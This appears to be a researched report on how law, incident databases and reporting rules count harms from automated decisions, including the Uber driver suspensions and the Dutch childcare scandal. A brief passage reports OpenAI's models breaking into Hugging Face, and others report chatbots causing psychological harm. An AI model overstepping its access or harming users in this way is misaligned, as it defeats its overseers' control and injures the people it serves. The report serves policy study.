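In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He was not on the list. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. A class of 8,185 people with similar alerts sued the bureau for failing to use reasonable procedures. The jury awarded each of them the same sum, and the appeals court then cut the punitive part to $3,936.88 per person. The total was still more than $40 million, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021).

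The Supreme Court divided the class by where the false alert had gone.

| Part of the class | Number | Could they sue over the careless procedures? |
|---|---|---|
| TransUnion gave a misleading report to a third party | 1,853 | Yes |
| The alert stayed in TransUnion's files | 6,332 | No |
| Total | 8,185 | |

Federal courts can hear only claims of concrete harm. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1,853 class members whose inaccurate credit reports TransUnion had sent to third parties had suffered "concrete reputational harm", which it compared to defamation. The other 6,332, about 77% of the class, had inaccurate files that TransUnion had not sent out, and the Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm. In a passage quoted in JD Supra's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, the Court wrote that an inaccuracy in an internal file "causes no concrete harm"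 if nobody outside the company sees it. The risk that TransUnion might later send the file to a lender was not enough either, at least in a claim for damages.

The same careless name-matching affected every member of the class. The two groups differed in whether a business happened to request a report during a seven-month period. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out some of the other reports at other times, but the majority found the inference too weak. The 1,853 figure therefore counts only disclosures proven within that period, and anyone who treats it as the number of people TransUnion harmed is assuming that the rest of the class was unharmed.

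Two other claims in the case are closer to the driver's. When consumers asked for their files, TransUnion sent the terrorist alert in a separate letter that lacked the required summary of their rights. All 8,185 consumers complained about the format of these mailings, but only Ramirez could sue because, SCOTUSblog reports, nobody else had shown that they had even opened them. Under this reasoning, someone who threw the driver's letter away unread has no case, even though people are likely to throw away a letter that gives no usable information.

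Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Congress had already decided such breaches deserved a remedy and that courts should respect its decision. He also said the ruling might be "a pyrrhic victory" for TransUnion, because plaintiffs could bring the same claims in state courts. KMK Law's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* explains that those courts don't all follow the federal rules on who may sue. A state court might therefore count the same 6,332 people as harmed even if a federal court would not.

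### Paying for a lost chance

*Carey* requires courts to decide whether a fair hearing would have changed the result. When no one can know, some courts award a share of the full damages. This approach is most developed in medical negligence, where a doctor's delay often deprives a patient of a chance of recovery.

Kimiyoshi Matsuyama died of stomach cancer after his doctor had failed for years to order the right tests. A Massachusetts jury put the full damages for his death at $875,000, and found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. Under the traditional rule, his family had to show that proper care would more likely than not have saved him. At 37.5% they would have recovered nothing for his death. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008) the state's highest court instead approved a proportional award:

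0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125.

The traditional rule produces odd total damages when many patients are in the same position. If doctors neglect 100 patients who each had a 40% chance of survival, about 40 people die who would have lived, and no family can recover damages. If each had a 60% chance, all 100 families recover in full, including the 40 or so whose relatives would have died anyway. Proportional damages give roughly the right total in both cases, although they overpay some families and underpay others.

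Courts disagree about whether to award damages for a lost chance of a better outcome. Britain's highest court refused them by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delayed cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The judges worried partly that facts about a patient's body may already settle his fate, so that the percentage reflects what the doctors don't know rather than something he had. Rowe makes much the same objection to treating risk as a harm. The judges also worried about how far the principle would spread through negligence law. American states are divided, and the Texas Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in 1993.

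In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager was to choose 12 winners from 50 finalists, and Eva Chaplin, an aspiring actress, missed her interview because his letter reached her too late. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the court upheld an award of £100 for the chance she had lost. Her complaint was about notice, and there was no right result to compare the outcome with, so her case is closer to a job applicant's than most medical lost-chance cases are.

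Suppose each benefit at the invented agency is worth $5,000, and the 5,000 people with defective letters lost an average 4% chance of getting one. Under a proportional rule, each person would receive $200, for a total of $1 million, the value of the 200 lost benefits. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, nobody would receive anything if the 4% average were all that was known about them. In practice a court would look at individual files, and the driver would again get nothing, so the proportional method is better for estimating harm to a group than for deciding individual claims.

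### European rights to information and review

American due process binds only public bodies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies as well. Three of its articles deal directly with automated decisions.

- Article 13 requires an organisation that collects data from people to tell them if it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.
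- Article 15 gives people a right to the same information later, on request.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

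In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

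The driver's numerical code fails this standard, but a sentence about the savings limit would probably pass, provided the refusal was automated. An auditor could apply the test to a sample of letters, though it would not show whether such explanations help people challenge a decision. Because people have to request information under Article 15, an organisation's log of requests mainly shows who knew they could ask.

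A breach of these rights does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from demographic data. It marked one man as sympathetic to a particular party, without his consent and without passing the inference to anyone else. He was offended and claimed €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in May 2023 that he needed to show an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

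His position was much like that of the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case, since a company held a damaging label about him that nobody outside it saw. The American court turned those people away for that reason. The European court would let them try to prove upset, however mild, and has since accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. The European court, like Parfit, therefore sets no minimum size for a harm, but neither approach helps people who never find out.

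### The fine on Uber

A regulator can act on a breach without the proof of damage that a compensation claim requires. The clearest example is a Dutch decision of August 2026. Its official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes incidents between 2018 and 2022 in which Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts. It temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud and those with low customer ratings, and permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while blocked.

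Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Some of the drivers may well have done these things. The regulator didn't have to decide, because it objected to what the CNIL, the French data protection authority, calls the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Drivers had the same right to human involvement whether or not the software had correctly identified them as cheating.

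The case started in France in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. In the third ruling, the Dutch authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 by leaving these decisions to software, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. According to the Board's summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

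Uber has appealed, and no court has yet issued a final ruling. In its statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber describes the policies as historic and "discontinued years ago", and says drivers now have human review and can appeal. According to Sterling, Uber also says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automation alone. Only the claim that Uber never did so contradicts the regulator's findings.

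Uber's other main argument is that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator has not published its own count of affected drivers, and the figures in circulation count quite different things. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the regulator also has not said how the fine divides between the missing human review and the missing information.

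| Figure | What it counts | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | French drivers behind the complaint | Drivers in other countries, and French drivers who did not come forward |
| 126 | Drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reports from Uber | Drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, and those deactivated in other years |
| About 120,000 | Drivers working for Uber in Europe during the infringements behind the €10 million fine | Nobody at that time, but it does not show whom the software acted against |

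The last figure comes from the Dutch authority's announcement of the earlier fine, *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*. Compared with that figure, Uber's 126 is about one driver in 950, though the two figures may not cover the same year. People also took fewer rides in 2021, a pandemic year, so multiplying 126 by the length of the case would not give a reliable total for ratings, let alone for fraud. The 171 is not a reliable total either, because it counts only the people who complained. A headline in TechRadar's *A computer should not make decisions on its own* presents it as the number of people affected, saying Uber used automated systems "to suspend 171 drivers".

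Uber is counting drivers who suffered one serious outcome. The regulator was concerned with breaches of duty, and its two findings must be counted differently. A breach of Article 22 occurs each time software alone makes a significant decision, so a driver suspended three times would count three times. The duty to inform under Article 13 arises when a company collects a driver's data, so it is arguably owed to every driver the software monitored, including those it never suspended. If Uber proved on appeal that a person had approved all 126 deactivations, those cases would drop out of the Article 22 count, but the Article 13 count would hardly change.

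The size of the fine does not help estimate the harm, because the authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which was about €44.5 billion according to Rijo. The fine was about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum was 4%. A company with half the turnover might have paid half as much for the same conduct. Dividing the fine by 126 drivers gives €6.5 million each, and dividing it by 120,000 gives about €6,900, but neither figure measures what a driver lost.

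None of the fine compensates the drivers. PersonalData.io, a group that helped the French drivers obtain data about the decisions, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action. Under the *Österreichische Post* ruling, the drivers in that action will have to prove damage as well as a breach. A driver suspended for a month should be able to show lost earnings fairly easily, but the claim would be much harder for a driver who was not informed and whose account stayed open.

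### Newer rights to explanation and review

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, when it held that a score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

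Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on output from an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one used for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. The right applies even if a person takes the final step, but the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article adds no right to have the decision reviewed, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, on which the article depends, until as late as December 2027.

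Colorado's 2024 AI law covered adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing when a high-risk AI system had contributed to them. The organisation using the system had to tell the person the main reasons for the decision and the system's part in it, let them correct wrong data, and let them appeal, with human review if technically feasible. State legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite, and the industry and the governor kept pressing for a narrower version.

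Colorado's 2024 law gave individuals no right to sue and left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so no claimant would have had to prove damage the way the Uber drivers must. It relied on the state's consumer protection statute, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction as a separate violation. A lender that sent 5,000 refusals without the required reasons could have faced 5,000 violations, even if none of the applicants should have got the loan.

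## What AI incident databases and reporting laws record

AI incident databases, and laws that require companies to report incidents, mostly count events in which an AI system led to harm, whereas Colorado's law would have counted breaches of a duty. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Depending on the definition, the hypothetical benefits agency's 5,000 defective letters could count as thousands of incidents, one incident or none.

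### Three definitions applied to the benefits agency

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue whose editors work mostly from press reports. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed three kinds of entry for it. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as one already in the database, so it can share that incident's number instead of getting a full entry.

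Suppose a journalist reported that the agency's system had counted the cleaner's wages twice. The refusal of her claim would be an incident, and the cases of other claimants with double-counted wages would be variants of it. The driver's letter is harder to classify because the editors' working definition covers harm to "people, property, or the environment" and doesn't mention rights. An editor would have to decide whether a useless letter harmed him.

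By 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at checkpoints run by Israeli security forces. Its editors had not accepted any of them as an incident, because nobody had documented a case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that the database could instead treat the system's existence as an effect on Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. They proposed the "issue" category partly to avoid losing such reports. By the same standard, a report about the agency's letters would count as an issue until somebody found a claimant like the cleaner.

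The incident must also be one that would not have happened without an AI system. If the agency's clerks had sent the same letters before it bought any software, the letters might fail this test, even though 5,000 people a year still get them. Missouri's congested phone lines would certainly fail it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader definition, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces. An incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events", and the harms it can lead to include violations of human rights and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental or labour rights. The driver's case therefore counts if the law where he lives treats notice of an appeal as part of such a right, even though he would have lost. The word "circumstance" could cover a letter template that has been in use for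 three years. The OECD calls a potentially harmful event a hazard, which would include a defective template that the agency had approved but not yet used.

Wei and Heim describe how the OECD's monitor finds incidents by searching the web for news stories. A broad definition of an incident therefore makes little difference to people if no journalist has written about how they were treated.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, classifies the harm in each incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that CSET calls a harm tangible only if there is an observable injury, loss or damage. An intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The cleaner's lost benefit is tangible, but the driver's harm is intangible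 at most. CSET's annotators found it hard to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred or only could have. The driver's harm is uncertain too, but anyone who reads his letter can see the defect.

| Scheme | The cleaner's refusal | The driver's letter | All 5,000 defective letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An incident, once somebody reports the double-counted wages | Probably an issue | One incident with many variants, if editors accept that the omission harmed people |
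| OECD | An incident | An incident, if the law protects notice as a fundamental right | One incident, as a circumstance or a series of events |
| CSET | Tangible harm | Intangible harm at most | Tangible harm for about 200 people and intangible harm, if any, for the rest |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a database entry

Paeth and colleagues, who help run the AIID, reviewed its first 750 or so incidents, which drew on more than 3,000 reports, to find out which were hard to record. They identified four problems, which they call temporal ambiguity, multiplicity, aggregate harm and epistemic uncertainty. Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

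The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud in their claims for childcare benefit, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and demanded the money back. Many families fell into severe debt, and many children ended up in foster care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who checked claims with high risk scores received no information about why the system had flagged those claims, so they could hardly have explained the reason to the parents.

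Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the harmful parts of the scandal's algorithm entered the process, and it is just as hard to say when the harm ended for a family with debts and a child in care. Incident records often lack such dates. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,901 incidents and had to date 865 of them by the database's listing date, because the records didn't include a start date for the harm.

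Multiplicity means that one system can harm many people in much the same way. The AIID lists the Dutch scandal as one incident, number 101, but an editor could equally count each family's case separately. The Dutch government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, so this choice could change the count for the scandal by a factor of more than ten thousand. Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale, since even a small error rate can affect thousands of people among millions of users.

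An aggregate harm emerges across thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them. The Dutch case is relatively easy because the damage to individual families was plain. The editors had more trouble with incident 348, a report that YouTube recommended more videos alleging election fraud to users who already doubted the result. This pattern is close to unexplained steering. It was unclear whether anyone who saw the videos had been harmed, but the editors included the incident because of the danger to society. Paeth and colleagues consider such entries perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

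An outsider may be unable to see how a system worked or how many people it affected, and even the system's owner may have lost the logs. It can also be impossible to tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. In the Netherlands, for example, harsh repayment rules and suspicious officials caused much of the harm alongside the algorithm.

One partial remedy is for annotators to record how sure they are. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures classification scheme, which the AIID also hosts, they mark each cause of a failure as known or potential. A similar record for the agency could list the missing appeal notice as known and a lost appeal as potential. But in 2024 the existing scheme covered only 188 incidents and CSET's covered 214, so at least 46% of the incidents in the database were in neither.

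Early reports can also understate the scale of a harm. In 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families, before the affair became a national scandal. The ombudsman was right about the procedure, but more than a hundred times as many families were affected.

### Harms that build up without an event

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) warn that harms which accumulate over months or years are unlikely to appear in these databases because of how the databases define incidents. They studied 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden.

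The omission could distort conclusions about who is harmed. Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li and colleagues suggest that cumulative harms, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, may fall largely on users. Some procedural harms may also fall largely on users, such as the customer who writes halting English to the bank's chatbot and has nothing to report after any one conversation.

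Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, while a lack of openness about a system's abilities or limits contributed to only three. These figures don't show that poor explanations are rare, because journalists are far more likely to write about a faked video of a politician than about a chatbot that didn't explain what it couldn't do.

Some cumulative and procedural harms are recorded when they end in a dramatic event. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children. They applied the category "erosion of due process" to a case at a school near Baltimore, where a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Nobody confirmed the alert before armed officers responded, and police handcuffed the student. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot.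 Jiao and colleagues note that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold.

The two cases probably would not have entered a database without the handcuffs and the death. If the school had quietly searched the student because of the same unchecked alert, the procedural defect would have been identical. The coding of recorded cases is also somewhat unreliable. The researchers' agreement on harm categories was 0.73 on a measure where 0.80 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions, and they disagreed most where the boundaries between categories are disputed.

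In the largest of these studies, Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents that had already become public, dating from 2016 to September 2026. They checked whether companies had disclosed the same types of risk to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

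| Type of incident | Share whose risk type the company disclosed before or after |
|---|---|
| All 1,901 incidents | 50% |
| System failures, such as false output or security weaknesses | 67% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of news | 2% |

Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and that harms spread across society seldom give any one person a claim. But disclosure can improve. Before 2024, the company hadn't disclosed the relevant type of risk in 85% of incidents in which systems demeaned or stereotyped social groups. Since then, the figure has been 3%.

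These results don't measure how many cumulative harms the databases miss, because every incident in the study was already in a database. The study counts an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits as one incident, so 9,001 is not the number of victims. Company filings would be of little use for the benefits agency, because a public agency doesn't file reports to investors. Three-quarters of the incidents likewise involved no company registered with the regulator.

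In aviation, where conditions are better, reporting can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots and ground staff often see the damage, and at least ten systems contribute reports. A claimant can't see a paragraph missing from a letter in the same way, and the agency that left it out may be the only organisation with all the letters.

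### What the AI Act requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to report incidents, so it doesn't depend on press coverage. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
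- "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for certain infringements that affect several countries. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

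Under the EU's AI Act, systems that decide who gets public benefits are high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for the rules that it can be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in an application for a public benefit. The rights clause, Article 3(49)(c), looks suited to the driver's case because it requires no loss beyond the infringement and doesn't contain the word "serious".

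The European Commission took a narrower view in draft guidance published in September 2025. The Act does not define "incident", which the draft describes as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. A system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or fails to reach the performance stated in its technical documentation. The draft also limits the rights clause to infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale".

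Suppose a vendor sells the agency a system that decides claims and writes the letters, but was not designed to mention or accept appeals. Its documentation specifies accurate calculations and clear printing, and the system delivers both. When it sends the driver a code and no appeal notice, it is working as designed, so there is arguably no incident or malfunction to report. The cleaner's double-counted wages may be reportable, because the draft lists misclassifications among its examples. The provider could therefore have to report a calculation error but not the design that prevented people from correcting it.

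Even if the authority accepted that the missing appeal was an incident, the provider could argue it was not a significant interference on a large scale. The draft gives no number for "large". All three of its examples under this heading concern unequal treatment, such as a hiring system that excludes people by ethnicity or a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. An agency that sends the same useless letter to everyone it refuses doesn't fit that pattern. A lawyer for the claimants could reply that the Charter also protects the right to an effective remedy, and that 5,000 letters a year is a large number. The draft gives no guidance on whether many small interferences add up to a significant one.

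The unplanned-deviation test is also open to dispute. A system that denies people a legal right has arguably not performed "as intended", because no lawful provider could have intended that. The draft also gives the example of a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, which would be reportable even if the system was following its training exactly. Still, a provider deciding within 15 days whether to report itself will probably prefer the narrower reading.

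The division of responsibility between the agency and the vendor makes a report even less likely. If the agency wrote the letters and bought only the software that decides claims, the vendor may never see one. The agency must tell the vendor when it identifies a serious incident, within 24 hours by the draft's interpretation, but it would first have to recognise that its own standard letter infringes rights. The draft also excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, and the vendor could blame the letters on the agency.

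The makers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind a bank's chatbot, have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. Even some conspicuous events may fall outside that duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but may not cover future incidents.

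These narrow tests come from a draft, and a final version could change them. The European Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025 on its consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which offers only the draft and a reporting template. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission planned to publish a final version that would apply from 2 August 2026. Even final guidance wouldn't bind the courts that interpret the Act.

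The delay to the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the main high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but its duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, so it would have little practical effect on the agency's vendor before December 2027. A hiring system already on sale by then could stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change.

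### California and New York

The two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern a different kind of danger. They apply to companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, so they would not cover the benefits agency or a vendor of claims software. They could apply to the developer of the model behind the bank's chatbot, but only for what the laws call critical safety incidents.

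*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as framed around "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The benefits lost at the agency are worth $1 million a year, a thousandth of the property threshold. That loss wouldn't count as property damage, and the law wouldn't add the years together. A chatbot that gave worse answers to millions of people with halting English might never injure anyone or damage any property.

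The differences between New York's and California's reporting laws hardly matter for procedural harms. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that, from January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has allowed 15 days since January 2026. New York authorities will hear about a catastrophe sooner, but a shorter deadline doesn't help with harms that developers don't have to report. The European rights clause at least gives a claimant's lawyer some basis for an argument.

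### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues went beyond reading the laws and tested how reporting criteria would work on real cases. They devised eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and other fields. An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
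2. Does the incident fall within the scope of the rules, or does an exclusion apply, as for military systems?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs immediate escalation, as with help to build a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require cooperation between countries?
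7. Did it cause irreversible harm that spread across borders?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The researchers applied these criteria to ten incidents. Five reached the highest category, "escalate": a state-sponsored hacking campaign, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and an effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. Two produced an "alert", one of them an exposed database that nobody was known to have exploited. The researchers discarded the other three. One was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, which they excluded because AI might have helped to detect the danger but did not cause it.

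The deepfake case shows the value of grouping incidents. At the peak, users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without their subjects' consent. An assessor might rate a single image 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, below the 4 required for escalation, but the images were escalated when assessed together. However, Gomez and colleagues also report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's detailed descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. Both escalations therefore depended on the researchers' judgement that the total harm was severe, and other assessors might have disagreed.

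An assessor using the framework would probably discard the agency's letters. The assessor could group all 5,000 because they share a template, but the severity would be low and the problem would stay within one country. That result is reasonable for deciding whether foreign governments should get involved. None of the ten incidents was a case of unfair procedure, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well criteria for such cases would work.

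Gomez and colleagues' more useful result explains why reporting rules miss harms. They identify four features of current frameworks, each of which affects the agency differently.

One problem is that most reporting triggers require confirmed harm. The researchers are mainly worried about dangers such as stolen model files, where waiting for a death would be too late. They note that the AI Act's rights clause is a partial exception. For the agency's letters, requiring proof of a lost benefit would cover only the 200 people who would have won an appeal, and they would be hard to find.

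The rules also assess incidents one at a time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does better by making banks combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Under such a rule, the agency could not treat each letter as a separate, trivial clerical matter.

The rules also contain legal thresholds that are hard to test. Before a company can apply the rights clause, somebody has to list the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and specify what a breach would look like in the company's data. DORA, by contrast, has measurable thresholds, such as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected. But even a measurable threshold requires deciding whom to include in the total. The agency's defective letters reach 25% of refused claimants but, if 100,000 people apply each year, only 5% of applicants.

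Finally, reporting rules are designed around events. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a continuing low-level harm across many people, with no start, end or single event to report. As evidence that such harms can be widespread, they cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential to undermine people's control over their own lives in fewer than one in 1,000, which could still mean more than a thousand cases.

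Ordinary reporting triggers don't work for a harm that is always present. If the harm meets the trigger, it does so permanently, and the authority can't use the trigger to decide when to act. If it doesn't, the authority never learns of the harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, an approach known as tolerance-based monitoring.

The agency's letters only partly fit the definition. Each one has a date and a recipient, and the agency could fix the defect in an afternoon by correcting the template. The letters are also much easier to count than psychological harm, if someone is willing to search the files. A chatbot that answers some customers slightly worse fits the definition better, because the defect can be identified only by comparing different customers' conversations.

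### The case for high thresholds

The European Commission has a good reason for wanting only serious incidents reported: without a filter, it argues, authorities would receive a stream of information that requires no action. If each defective letter were a separate incident, the invented agency alone would produce about 96 reports a week. The authority would have seven days to respond to each one, and a report about a dangerous medical system might be delayed as a result. Counted the same way, the Grok images would have produced about 160,000 reports a day at their peak rate.

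Voluntary databases have the same problem and fewer staff to handle it. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because editors who had to process every event by hand would soon be overwhelmed. Too many trivial entries could also make it harder for researchers to find the important ones.

High thresholds may also make reporting more honest. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant for learning from mistakes works poorly if reporters fear punishment. A vendor that risked a fine for every badly worded letter would have a strong reason not to examine its letters. Aviation partly avoids this conflict. In the United States, operators must always report accidents, which involve death, injury or substantial damage, but reports of lesser incidents are generally voluntary.

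These arguments are persuasive against a separate report for every letter, but much weaker against a single report about the template, which would describe one cause and require one correction. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that companies may already combine similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, although this apparently refers to the rules for general-purpose models. The agency could file one report stating that the template had omitted the right to appeal, when the omission began and how many people had received the letter. An authority could probably deal with that report faster than with one disputed refusal.

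## Experiments that test for unequal service and hidden steering

A researcher can write to a bank's chatbot as two different customers and compare the chats. A customer can't make this comparison because she sees only her own chat.

### How a paired test works

A researcher chooses a request, such as a question about an overdraft fee, and writes two versions that differ only in one trait of the person asking. She sends each version many times, in a new conversation each time, and compares the two sets of replies. Repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same request differently from one day to the next.

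Fair housing groups have long used this method, sending testers of different races but similar means to the same estate agents. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2004 experiment in which fictitious job applications with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

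Suppose the bank's chatbot sends 6% of customers who write fluent English to a general help page, and 8% of those who write halting English. Out of 100 customers with halting English, eight get the help page, but about six of them would have got it anyway. Nothing in the eight conversations shows which two would not. If the researcher holds n conversations as each customer, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the measured gap, is

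√(0.06 × 0.94 / n + 0.08 × 0.92 / n).

| Conversations per version | Help pages expected | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 and 8 | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 60 and 80 | 1.1 points |
| 5,000 | 300 and 400 | 0.5 points |

Chance would often produce a two-point gap in either direction with 100 conversations per group, but only about once in 10,000 tests with 5,000 per group. If a million customers with halting English write to the bank each year, a two-point gap sends 20,000 more of them to the help page.

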